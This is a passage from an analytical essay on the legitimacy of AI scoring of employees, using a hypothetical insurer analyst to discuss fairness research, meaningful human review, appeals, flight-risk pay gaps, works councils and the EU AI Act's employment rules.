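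Someone must also be accountable for the assessment. Suppose Marta asks why she was left out, and her manager refers her to the personnel department, which says the supplier designed the score. The supplier says the insurer chose the settings. All three may be telling the truth, but Marta has nobody who can defend the decision or correct it.

Finally, the employer must be entitled to make this kind of judgement. The insurer could read Marta's private messages and still meet the other four conditions. A divorce may well affect her work, and the insurer could explain its conclusion, hear her appeal and name a responsible director. But it has no authority to judge that part of her life.

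### The employer as a government

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions, so a firm governs its staff. Such a government is private if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. On this view, the insurer exercises power over Marta when it rates her potential, and it owes her a justification for doing so.

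The usual objection is that employees agree to this authority and can leave. Anderson replies that a ruler can be a dictator even if citizens are free to emigrate. Marta would also have to give up her income and four years of standing in the firm to escape one rating.

Wang and colleagues allow private firms more latitude than governments, but they expect more justification when a decision has serious consequences, when the person has little choice, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A job applicant rejected by one firm can try others that use different criteria. Marta can apply elsewhere too, but only the insurer decides who leads its claims team. By the same reasoning, the insurer needs a stronger justification to use a score to dismiss her than to suggest a course.

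Anderson's argument supports limiting what an employer may judge and giving employees some say, perhaps collectively, in how it judges them. It does not show that an insurer should be barred from choosing its own team leaders.

### Judging an individual by statistics

Marta might object that the software has judged people like her rather than Marta herself. In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using the relevant information about them that is reasonably available, which can include statistics. By that standard, the insurer could use figures on how similar employees had done and still treat Marta as an individual, provided it also considered the year she spent training new analysts.

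Benjamin Eidelson sets a more demanding standard in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). In his view, a person who judges Marta must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life. They must also respect her capacity to choose for herself, so they should not assume that her type determines her future decisions.

Marta's 35% flight risk does badly on this test. It rose because she had gone two years without a pay rise and had a new manager, both of which the insurer decided. Nothing in the calculation reflects a choice she made. A score for the leadership programme could do better if it counted the analysts she had volunteered to train.

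Defenders of software reply that managers generalise too. A manager who believes that quiet people make poor team leaders is also judging Marta by past cases, probably only a few. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that statistics are wrong in themselves, because every prediction about a person relies on what happened to others. Simple formulas have also, on average, predicted performance better than experts, which strengthens the reply.

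But the reply does not justify any particular generalisation, whether a manager or a model makes it, and a practical difference between the two remains. Marta can ask her manager why being quiet matters, describe the meetings she has run and see whether the manager reconsiders. Software with fixed inputs cannot take account of what she says unless someone has provided a place to record it. Some managers do not listen either, and some give reasons that are not their real ones. The claim to individual treatment therefore requires that Marta's own conduct counts and that she can add evidence of it, but not that her employer abolish scores.

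### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then use that prediction to make a decision about the person. They call this predictive optimization. A flight-risk model that determines who receives a retention bonus fits the definition. SAP's points formula does not, because people wrote the rule. Nor does a model that copies managers' ratings of employees' potential, because it imitates past judgements rather than predicting an outcome.

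Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. Wang and colleagues list 47 possible examples on their website, of which they studied eight closely, including HireVue's software for predicting applicants' job performance. They tested the eight against seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome the model predicts may differ from the one that matters.
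- The people in the training data may differ from those the model later assesses.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Error rates may differ between groups, and technical changes do not remove the causes.
- A proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure.

The paper found concrete or partial evidence that each of the seven objections applied to each of the eight systems. None of the systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest its decisions.

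Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer has to justify the system and critics do not have to prove that it does harm. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they write instead that their concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

Wang and colleagues argue, without adopting a theory of legitimacy, that a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. An employer could therefore meet this minimum by promising less. The insurer, for example, might claim only that its score identifies successful team leaders more often than managers do, publish the results and pay for appeals.

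The evidence is also limited, because much of it is partial and Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for being particularly consequential. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and Marta's alternative is a manager who may predict less well. Their argument is most convincing as a rule that puts the burden of proof on the insurer, which holds the data and can run a trial, while Marta cannot see how the software scored her colleagues. Wang and all three colleagues later co-wrote a paper with Liu, Raji and others (2025) that returns to their first objection, the gap between predicting an outcome and intervening to change it.

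### What people perceive as fair

Experiments on perceived fairness can show which conditions matter to the people being judged, but because they measure acceptance, they cannot establish whether an assessment is legitimate.

In an early case at Google, managers proposed using algorithms in hiring and promotion decisions. The engineers rejected the idea, even though management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate. *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, a 2020 paper by Newman, Fast and Harmon, argues that people react this way because they feel an algorithm reduces them to numbers and takes those numbers out of context. In three of the paper's five experiments, participants rated the fairness of the same kind of decision, on a scale from 1 to 7, when an algorithm or people made it.

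| Decision | Participants | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions or layoffs | 199 online workers | 4.21 | 4.92 |
| Promotions, layoffs and pay at a university | 1,654 university employees | 3.35 | 3.52 |
| Performance reviews | 197 students | 3.87 | 4.35 |

In the first experiment, participants thought the algorithm used more factors than managers did (7.5 against 6.0), but that it gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude. This supports the idea that people object to what an algorithm leaves out.

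The university experiment is the most relevant to employees, and it found the smallest effect, 0.11 standard deviations. Newman and colleagues also varied what the process measured. Employees rated the process 3.58 when it considered leadership skills, attitudes and potential, and 3.30 when it considered profitability, hours and project completion. The choice of measures therefore mattered somewhat more than whether software applied them. Only about one in six of the staff invited took part, and they were reacting to a proposal rather than a decision about themselves.

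The kind of task also matters. In an experiment that Min Kyung Lee published in 2018, people found algorithmic and human decisions about equally fair for tasks that seemed mechanical, such as scheduling work. They found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones for hiring and evaluating work, which they thought needed human skills.

Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, studied whether people feel treated with respect when decisions are made about them. They analysed responses from 446 North American adults, who each read up to three of 24 scenarios. In one, either a manager or an AI algorithm analyses the same data and decides whether to recommend an employee for a training course the employee badly wants. People generally felt more respected when a human decided and when the decision was favourable, but on some measures they preferred a favourable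 AI decision to an unfavourable human one. In surveys, employees' satisfaction with automated assessments may therefore reflect little more than whether they got the result they wanted.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, separated outcome from process in nine surveys, each of 384 to 538 Americans. Participants rated the legitimacy of companies' decisions from −100 to +100. The decisions concerned hiring, insurance claims, advertisements, music and videos, so none involved existing staff.

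| Decision | No appeal | Appeal to a review board |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome | −4 | 18 |
| Good outcome, partly based on race | −34 | −25 |
| Bad outcome, partly based on race | −44 | −33 |

Being able to appeal mattered most to people who imagined losing, but it did not make up for an unacceptable standard. Even an arbitrary factor, such as the day of the week, lowered ratings sharply. Compared with telling people that a computer had decided, hiring a professional to oversee the system lowered ratings by 6.5 points in one survey and made no significant difference in three others. Participants seem to have valued being able to challenge the result more than having a human involved. But they only read about the appeal, so a company could probably have received the same ratings with one that never succeeded.

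These experiments predate the widespread use of language models at work, and more recent evidence shows that people do not always prefer human judgement. The University of New Hampshire (2025) reported research in which people considered AI evaluation more trustworthy when they had reason to worry that a human evaluator would be biased. An employee whose manager has always underrated her may prefer to be scored by an algorithm.

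Jebaratnam (2026), in *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough*, summarises a rapid review of nine studies of AI appraisal published between 2019 and 2025. The systems were more consistent and predicted better, but this did not automatically make employees trust them or see them as fair. Employees responded better when they could understand and question an evaluation, when the data related to their jobs, and when they had helped to introduce the system. Nine studies are a small basis for general rules, and firms that consult their staff may be more trusted for other reasons.

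The review's emphasis on transparency seems to conflict with Newman and colleagues' fifth experiment, in which 213 students prepared for a video interview. Telling them which factors would count, and how heavily, made a human evaluator seem fairer but did not make an algorithm seem fairer. This may be because the students learned the general criteria but not the reasons for their own results, and had no chance to question them. If so, employers have to explain and reconsider individual decisions as well as publish the criteria.

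### When human review is real

In the Eurobarometer survey, nine in ten companies said that people take the decisions, but this is little evidence of how much those people contribute. Suppose the insurer's software recommends for or against 200 employees, and the department head has four hours to approve the list, or 72 seconds per employee. The head sees a score and a short summary for each one. Disagreeing with the software requires a written justification, while agreeing takes one click. Under these conditions, even a conscientious manager would approve almost every recommendation.

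Managers may often agree with the software because it is usually right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that their review is a formality. The insurer could test this by asking managers to judge some cases before they see the score, then showing them the score and counting how often they change their minds. It could also insert test records containing known mistakes, such as a missing year of experience. If reviewers catch only two out of 20, the review gives employees little protection.

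Managers' skill in assessing staff is harder to restore than their time. Giermindl and colleagues list the erosion of managers' competence as a peril. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible. A manager who has spent five years approving reviews drafted by software has had little practice in observing someone's work, weighing conflicting evidence and defending a conclusion, and new managers may never learn to do these things. The insurer could preserve the skill by having managers assess a random tenth of their staff without software each year, which would also provide independent judgements to compare with the scores.

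A reviewer needs certain information and powers to make a difference.

| What the reviewer needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The employee's record and comments, before seeing the score | The score shapes how the reviewer reads everything else |
| The standard, and the facts that most affected the score | The reviewer cannot tell which errors matter |
| The score's margin of error | A difference of two points looks meaningful |
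| The people passed over as well as those selected | The reviewer never sees most of the missed talent |
| Enough time, and no penalty for disagreeing | Approval is the easiest option |
| The power to correct the record and change the outcome | The review ends with a comment on file |

The fourth row could matter most. In the earlier promotion example, 30 of the software's 34 errors concerned people it had wrongly passed over. A manager who checked only the recommended names could not correct any of those 30.

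Giving human reviewers only narrow powers is also a problem. Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about a firm's end-of-year bonuses. When a personnel team could adjust the algorithm's figure by up to 10%, participants considered the process similar to a fully algorithmic one. When the team decided first and could consult the algorithm, they considered the decision about as fair as a purely human one. Their scepticism about the 10% limit was reasonable. If a programme requires a score of 70, a reviewer with that limit cannot help anyone who scored 63 or less, however serious the mistake in the record.

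Giving reviewers wide discretion carries a risk, because frequently overruling a formula tends to make its predictions worse. Reviewers should therefore start by correcting any factual errors. If they still disagree with the result, they should be able to overrule it, but should record a reason that relates to the standard. The insurer can then follow what happens to those employees and learn which kinds of disagreement improve on the formula.

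### Marta's appeal

Suppose the insurer has 200 employees eligible for a leadership programme with 20 places. Its software scores each out of 100, with up to 40 points for handling difficult claims, 30 for supervisory experience and 30 for colleagues' feedback. The insurer offers 18 places to the highest scorers, the lowest of whom has 70 points. It holds the other two until it has dealt with appeals, since an employee who wins an appeal gains little if the programme is already full.

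Marta scored 64 and is not on the list. She never applied, so without notice she would not know that anyone had considered her. The insurer therefore writes to all 200 employees on the day it makes the offers. It tells them that software scored them, what the programme is for, who is responsible for the decision and how to challenge it within 15 working days.

Her message also gives the reasons. She received 34 of the 40 points for difficult claims, 24 of the 30 for feedback and only 6 of the 30 for supervising, because her file shows no period in charge of a team. She can open the records behind each figure and see an anonymous summary of the people who received offers. She learns far more from this than from "64, not recommended", and she can see at once that the assessment missed the three months she ran the team while its leader was ill and the year she spent training new analysts.

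She adds both facts and names two people who can confirm them. Her manager is one of them and so will know about the appeal, but the insurer keeps it out of her personnel file and the data that the software uses. Otherwise, contesting one score could lower the next. Konjen argues that employees should be able to put data in context as well as challenge them. For example, Marta might accept that her file count fell last spring but explain that she was running the team at the time.

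A trained reviewer from another department then makes a fresh decision, judging the corrected record against the published standard before looking at either score. The software also rescores the record, using the same rule as for everyone else. With her months in charge included, Marta now has 15 points for supervising and 73 in total. The reviewer agrees that she meets the standard and gives her one of the two places.

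If the correction had raised her only to 68, the reviewer might have refused her a place, explained that she still needed more experience of supervising, and offered to let her cover for another team leader before the next round. She would have lost, but the reviewer would have heard her evidence and given her a reason she could act on. If more than two people had won their appeals, the insurer would have had to add places or guarantee them for the next programme.

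Wang and colleagues are right that appeals reduce the savings from automation. If 18 of the 182 employees without an initial offer appeal, and each case takes three hours, the insurer spends 54 hours on them. That is reasonable for a yearly decision that affects people's careers. Reviewing appeals this way would be impractical for a ranking of vacancies that changes every day, so there it makes more sense to let employees see every job and edit their own profiles.

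Marta's successful appeal also reveals a fault that may affect others. If the software missed her three months in charge because the personnel system does not record temporary roles, it will have missed other employees' temporary roles too. The insurer should look for those employees and correct their scores, even if they did not appeal.

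## How does individual treatment affect pay, solidarity and workers' collective voice?

Marta found the mistake in her leadership score because the insurer showed her the records behind it. Employees without such access often discover a problem by comparing themselves with a colleague. If Marta learns that Tom earns more for the same job, she has a reason to ask why. Personalisation makes comparison harder, because colleagues have different targets, projects, courses and pay rises for reasons they may not be able to see.

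Employees who bring equal-pay claims, like those who bring other discrimination claims, usually have to point to a comparable colleague, and they also have to know what that colleague earns. If software has steered Marta towards complex injury claims and Tom towards supervision, the insurer can argue that they no longer do equal work, even though its own software created the difference.

Comparison also helps people recognise a shared grievance. Suppose the insurer sets all 200 analysts a target of 60 files a week, and most of them miss it. They soon discover they share a complaint and can take it to the department head together. If software gives each analyst a personal target between 50 and 70 files, the same excessive pressure can look like individual failures to keep up.

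Individual treatment also weakens collective bargaining. Suppose 50 of the analysts get individual rises of 6% a year and the other 150 get 2%. A union campaign for 4% for everyone offers nothing to the 50, who are also the people the insurer most wants to keep. The union therefore loses the support of the members with the most leverage.

### How colleagues react to individual deals

Employees negotiated individual terms with their managers long before software could estimate who might resign. Researchers call these arrangements idiosyncratic deals, or i-deals. For example, an employee might arrange to work from home on Fridays or to spend a month in another department. Most of the research concerns the people who get the deals, but some examines how their colleagues react.

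*The effects of coworkers' development idiosyncratic deals on employees' cooperation intention*, a study of 284 employees in China, found that employees who saw a colleague get a special deal on their development were less willing to cooperate, and that feelings of unfairness helped explain why. Colleagues may mind deals about working hours less. *Are your gains threat or chance for me* (2024), which studied 253 pairs of employees and coworkers, found that coworkers were more likely to accept deals about flexibility. It also considers whether people see a colleague's deal as a threat to their own status or as a sign that they could get one later. Gachayeva (2024), in *Through the Lens of Fairness*, argues that comparison alone does not explain these reactions and points to how well the employer implements the deals.

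Software can remove some of the conditions that make an individual deal acceptable to colleagues. When Tom negotiates Fridays at home, Marta can ask how he did it and request the same. If a model recommends a 6% rise for Tom because it predicts he will leave, Marta may never hear about it, and Tom did nothing she could copy. Secrecy may prevent some resentment towards the insurer at first, but if Marta finds out, she will resent both her lower pay and the concealment.

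Employees may also accept lower pay when software manages them. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports this finding, but also notes that AI management is often hard to simulate realistically in controlled experiments. If the finding holds in ordinary jobs, a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that pay is fair.

### Paying people not to leave

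Suppose Tom and Daniel, Marta's partly deaf colleague, perform equally well and both earn $50,000. The insurer's model rates Tom's risk of quitting as high and Daniel's as low, so the insurer raises Tom's pay by 6% a year and Daniel's by 2%.

| | Tom's salary | Daniel's salary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| After one year | $53,000 | $51,000 | $2,000 |
| After two years | $56,200 | $52,000 | $4,200 |
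| After three years | $59,600 | $53,100 | $6,500 |
| After four years | $63,100 | $54,100 | $9,000 |
| After five years | $66,900 | $55,200 | $11,700 |

After five years Tom earns 21% more than Daniel for equally good work. Even if both then get the same percentage rise every year, the gap in dollars will keep growing. For the same salary bill in the fifth year, the insurer could have given both men rises of about 4.1% a year, bringing each salary to about $61,100.

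The policy may not make financial sense either. Over the five years, Tom receives about $33,400 more than he would have with 2% rises, which exceeds the $30,000 cost of replacing a leaver in the earlier examples. Even if the rises were certain to keep Tom, the insurer would have saved money by letting him go, unless it also had to pay his replacement more. A one-off retention bonus of $5,000 would cost far less and leave the two salaries equal.

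Raising pay because a model predicts that someone will leave differs from matching a rival's offer, although an employer might defend both as the usual practice of paying more to keep people whom competitors want. If a rival offers Tom $60,000, matching the offer recognises what he can earn elsewhere. Tom has to obtain that offer, and Daniel can look for one too if he knows that this is how people get rises. An employer using a flight-risk model can give Tom a rise without any offer, and Daniel has no way of knowing that his apparent loyalty is costing him money. Once employees work this out, they have a reason to look as if they might leave.

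The employees a model scores as unlikely to leave probably include many who would find it hard to change jobs. Daniel, for example, would have to arrange written feedback and meeting captions again with a new employer. Others are likely to include parents who need a job near their children's school, older staff, people whose right to live in the country depends on their employer, and anyone in a town with only one large insurer. The model can give them low scores without any data on these circumstances if people with similar records rarely resign. Daniel's score may also fail to reflect that his pay is falling behind. In the simple flight-risk model described earlier, two years without a pay rise increased the score, but Daniel gets a rise every year.

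A pay policy based on predictions of who might quit could disadvantage women, among others. At the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, women were less likely to leave than men with the same ratings, and managers gave higher ratings for potential to people they thought might quit. That evidence concerns ratings and promotion, not pay.

Suppose half of the men at the insurer get the 6% rises and only a quarter of the women do. If they all started on $50,000, the men would earn $61,100 on average after five years and the women $58,100, or about 5% less. A woman who compared her pay with one man's might find that they earned the same. She would need figures for the whole department to see the pattern, and she is unlikely to get them on her own.

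### Individual pay in gig work

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) describes a more extreme form of individual pay. Dubal uses the term for when firms pay individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and detailed data on things such as location, behaviour, supply and demand. The firm may pay each worker as little as it thinks that worker will accept, much as a shop that practises price discrimination charges each customer as much as it thinks that customer will pay.

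The evidence comes from gig work. Dubal spent several years studying ride-hail drivers in California, whom companies such as Uber and Lyft treat as independent contractors. The drivers could not predict their hourly earnings, and those who depended most on the income often compared the work to gambling. Drivers were also paid differently for largely the same work, which set them against one another as they wondered what they were doing wrong or what others had figured out.

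Drivers have tried to compare pay offers themselves. WFDD (2023), an American radio station, reported that two brothers had opened their Uber apps in the same room. The app showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one brother slightly more. The test doesn't establish why the offers differed. Uber has called suggestions that it varies pay by profiling its users "completely unfounded", and Dubal acknowledges having no way to judge whether this denial is accurate.

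A pay formula that does not use personal characteristics can still produce a pay gap that no individual would notice. Research involving Uber's chief economist found that women driving for the company earned about 7% less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the system for assigning rides used gender. The researchers had data from more than a million drivers, far more than a group of drivers could collect by comparing what they saw on their phones.

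### How far it has reached employees

Dubal distinguishes two kinds of wages. The first are based only on productivity and are most evident in ordinary employment. The second also use other personal data to minimise labour costs and are more common in on-demand work. Tom's rises are closer to the second kind, because they depend on how likely he is to leave, not on how well he works. Dubal warns that individual pay has already reached hospitals, but one of the examples is software that assigns tasks to porters and nurses and judges their performance. Assigning tasks changes a driver's hourly earnings but not the pay of a nurse on a fixed hourly wage.

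In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, a 2025 brief from the American research organisation Equitable Growth, Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón looked for evidence beyond gig work. They examined 500 vendors of AI for managing workers and judged 20 to be at high risk of enabling this kind of pay. Five of the 20 made products for customer service, four for health care, one for deliveries, one for manufacturing and nine for use across industries. Sixteen linked their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most did not let workers see the data or logic behind pay calculations.

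This is useful evidence about what employers can buy, but much weaker evidence about how they set pay. The brief names large companies that use some of these vendors' tools, including Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive, but a company can use software to analyse calls without using it to calculate wages. For several vendors, the brief only "suspects" that customers use the products in decisions about pay. It does not compare the pay of employees doing the same job at any of these companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* is more cautious, saying that the practice may not yet be widespread outside gig work. It argues that American states should act before it becomes so.

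A better-documented case comes from IBM in Japan, where, according to Fordham Law News, unionised employees complained in 2020 that the company refused to explain how it used AI to help evaluate staff and decide on salary increases. A labour relations commission investigated, and IBM agreed in a settlement to tell the union which 40 categories of data it used. The case shows an employer using AI in decisions about individual employees' pay, but not that it paid people less because they seemed unlikely to leave. It also shows how a union can help employees, since it took collective action and an official investigation to obtain a list of the data.

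### An experiment in consultation

Employees may have more influence over a system if they discuss it before their employer introduces it. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD experiment on this question with workers in three German manufacturing firms. The participants worked with a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected both productivity, which mattered to the firms, and job quality, which mattered to the workers. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should work.

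These consultations led to agreement on a design that the people involved judged would keep the firm's productivity gains while improving the workers' jobs.

Suppose, for example, that the insurer's software assigns Marta her files one at a time, in a fixed order, which saves the 30 minutes a day she used to spend choosing. Marta and her colleagues might point out that they need a break from distressing cases. A designer who had never handled claims might not think of offering them a choice of three files, which would let them take that break and might still save the insurer most of the 30 minutes.

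The experiment supports a modest conclusion. Aloisi and De Stefano write that consultation in the three firms preserved productivity gains while improving job quality, but Milanez reports only that the participants thought the agreed design would do so. Because this was a simulation, no worker risked a lower income if the design turned out badly, and no manager had to meet a target with it. The firms also had works councils, so their staff and managers may have been used to negotiating. Milanez calls for research with more participants and in other sectors and countries. Pay would be a harder test, because raising Daniel's pay costs the insurer money, whereas giving him a choice of files may cost it almost nothing.

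### Works councils in practice

A works council is an elected body that represents a firm's employees, with legal rights to information, consultation or consent. In Germany, employees can elect one in any establishment with at least five staff. According to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, German works councils share decisions with management on working hours, leave schedules, monitoring and dismissal procedures.

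Employers take these powers seriously. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide for heads of human resources, describes German works councils as having "a veto, not just a voice" over AI that can monitor performance or behaviour. It warns that a badly drafted agreement can commit a company to terms that are hard to uphold. It advises companies to involve the council early, explain the technology before negotiating, and write agreements about categories of use rather than individual products, which are soon replaced. It also says that councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows. These benefits are self-reported, and companies with good labour relations may be more likely to involve their councils.

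Researchers have mainly studied such councils through a few cases at a time. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. In both countries, worker representatives used collective voice to protect employees' privacy. Doellgast told Greco (2023) that legal rights are crucial, but that countries can give workers a say in different ways. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares attempts by works councils at three German information and communications technology companies to influence which AI tools their employers adopt and how they use them. The three companies share a country and an industry, so national law and the type of business cannot easily explain differences between them. The comparison is therefore useful for studying the conditions in which a council gains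 influence, but three technology companies are a poor guide to how often councils succeed elsewhere.

The wider evidence is also limited. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project on German works councils, states that remarkably little is known about the institutions needed for AI that supports workers. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (2025), an International Labour Organization working paper, collects examples from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa. These show that negotiation over AI is possible under many legal systems, but researchers may be more likely to study successful negotiations.

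Works councils can also be wrong. In Grabe and Sliwka's trial, the council had argued against showing managers the technicians' test results, but hiding the results led to less training. A council and an employer that disagree about a system could settle it with a similar trial.

A council's main advantage on pay is that it can ask about everyone's. The insurer's council could request an anonymous table of pay rises by sex, age, disability and predicted flight risk, and would quickly find the 5% gap between men and women. It could then propose paying retention money as one-off bonuses, or limiting the difference in rises between equally good colleagues to two percentage points. Daniel would benefit from either rule without needing to know what Tom earns.

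### Should employers have to bargain?

Employers' bodies and unions both say they favour agreements on AI at work, but they disagree about whether the law should require more of employers. BDA, Germany's central employers' association, represents one million companies with 30.5 million workers. In *AI at work* (2026), BDA complains that too many EU laws already regulate AI and algorithmic management. In *Only competitive companies can create quality jobs* (2026), a response to the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act, it argues that new rules would interfere with working practices that firms have developed over many years. It asks the EU to remove overlaps between existing laws, including those with the German statute on works councils. BDA prefers agreements between unions and employers because they can suit a particular industry and help people accept the technology. The German digital industry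 association Bitkom takes a similar view in its position paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (December 2025), and sees no current need for additional labour rules specific to AI.

The complaint about overlap is partly justified. An employer that has to describe the same software in different ways to several authorities spends money without helping Marta, and a small firm may avoid useful software altogether. But removing duplicate paperwork is different from rejecting new rights. If no existing law entitles Daniel's representatives to see how the insurer sets pay rises, a rule giving them that right would not duplicate existing law.

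Unions doubt that voluntary agreement is enough. TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms in the OECD's employer survey said they consulted workers, but mainly consulted managers. It argues that only strong regulation and full bargaining rights can correct the imbalance of power. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) cites an EU survey in which 62% of workers said their employer used digital technology to manage them. Only 18% had received a detailed explanation, 12% had access to their personal data and 6% could see the results of the automated analysis. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if the employer tells them about a system shortly before installing it, so bargaining should cover its design as well as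 its introduction.

These figures show that many employers tell their staff little, which undermines the claim that existing practice is adequate, but they are not evidence that compulsory bargaining would produce better systems. TUAC cites evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions, though Nordic workplaces also differ from others in many other ways.

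Voluntary agreements have had mixed results. European unions and employers negotiated over telework and the right to disconnect for 13 months in 2022 and 2023. According to ETUC, which was a party to the dispute, the talks failed when employers' organisations withdrew at the final stage. But unions and employers in central government reached a European agreement on digitalisation that covers the same subjects.

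Bargaining power matters most when interests conflict. If the insurer only has to consult the works council, it can introduce retention pay despite the council's objections. If it needs the council's consent, it has to offer something in return, such as a limit on the pay gap between equal performers. But a council with a veto could also block software that would have shown Marta vacancies her manager kept quiet about. And because a majority elects the council, it may bargain hard over everyone's targets and overlook Daniel's need for written feedback.

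## What do laws in force and in preparation require?

The law tends to protect employees more strongly the closer a decision comes to dismissal. Three cases show where the protection starts. In the first, the insurer's software recommends that Marta take the course on complex injury claims instead of the one on supervising staff. In the second, it rates her potential as low, which blocks her promotion. In the third, it gives her a low performance score, and the insurer dismisses her because of it. Her rights in each case depend on where she works.

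### The employment entry in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that fall into this category. For people already employed, these include AI systems intended to make decisions affecting terms of work, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. *Recital 57*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes these systems as high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights.

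The low potential rating and the dismissal score both fit this entry, and the insurer could not avoid it just by having a manager sign off the result. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines apply a functional test, so they cover scores, shortlists and rankings that meaningfully shape access to roles even if a person makes the final decision.

The Act exempts a listed system that does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, so a system that rates employees' potential is profiling them. Profiling does not by itself put a system on the list, so the course recommender,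 which profiles Marta, is high-risk only if its purpose falls within the employment entry.

Lawyers disagree about how much the entry covers. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* advises that the tools its clients ask about are generally not high-risk, but concedes that this is not always clear-cut. That advice is hard to reconcile with the worked examples in the European Commission's *Employment*.

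| System in the Commission's examples | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Feedback and recommendations on voluntary training, shown only to the employee | No |
| Job-search tool that a candidate runs outside the employer's control | No |
| Writing assistant that polishes finished promotion reports | No, because it is exempt |
| Software that ranks candidates for internal or external recruiters | Yes |
| Employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers | Yes |
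| Software that allocates a law firm's work by associates' past behaviour | Yes |

By these examples, the course recommendation is outside the entry if only Marta sees it and it does not influence her manager's decisions. That reasoning no longer applies if the software also assigns the last place on the supervision course.

The examples do not include an internal talent marketplace that shows vacancies to employees. The job-search tool is not high-risk because the candidate controls it, whereas the insurer controls its marketplace. The Commission also treats targeted job advertising as high-risk because it affects who learns about a vacancy. A ranking that puts the team-leader post far down Marta's list has the same effect, so it is probably high-risk too. However, the guidance on classification was still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC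 Beachcroft.

The example of the writing assistant is also limited to software that edits the language after managers have chosen the rating and written the justification. SAP's tool does more, because it writes the justification itself.

A system's classification depends on the purpose its supplier states, but an employer can change that purpose by using the system differently. Microsoft says its skills service is not designed for employment decisions. If the insurer used the profiles to choose team leaders, or a general chatbot to rate employees' potential, Article 25 of the Act could make it responsible for the supplier's duties.

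### What the Act requires, and when

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), they must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. This duty does not require employers to bargain, but *Recital 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that the Act leaves existing duties to consult workers intact.

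These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

The postponement matters more because the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, a supplier can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties. A product first sold in November 2027 could therefore rate Marta in 2030 without ever having met them. Suppliers update cloud software often, so many products may lose the exemption, depending on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030,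 even if their design does not change.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Marta's dismissal would qualify if she believed it harmed her in one of these ways, and the blocked promotion probably would too. A course recommendation is unlikely to have significant enough effects.

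It is unclear whether Marta can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the start date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change that date and postponed only three sections of a different chapter, but one of those sections contains the rules on which systems are high-risk. The insurer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so there is nothing to explain. Marta could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 as well if they had wanted that result.

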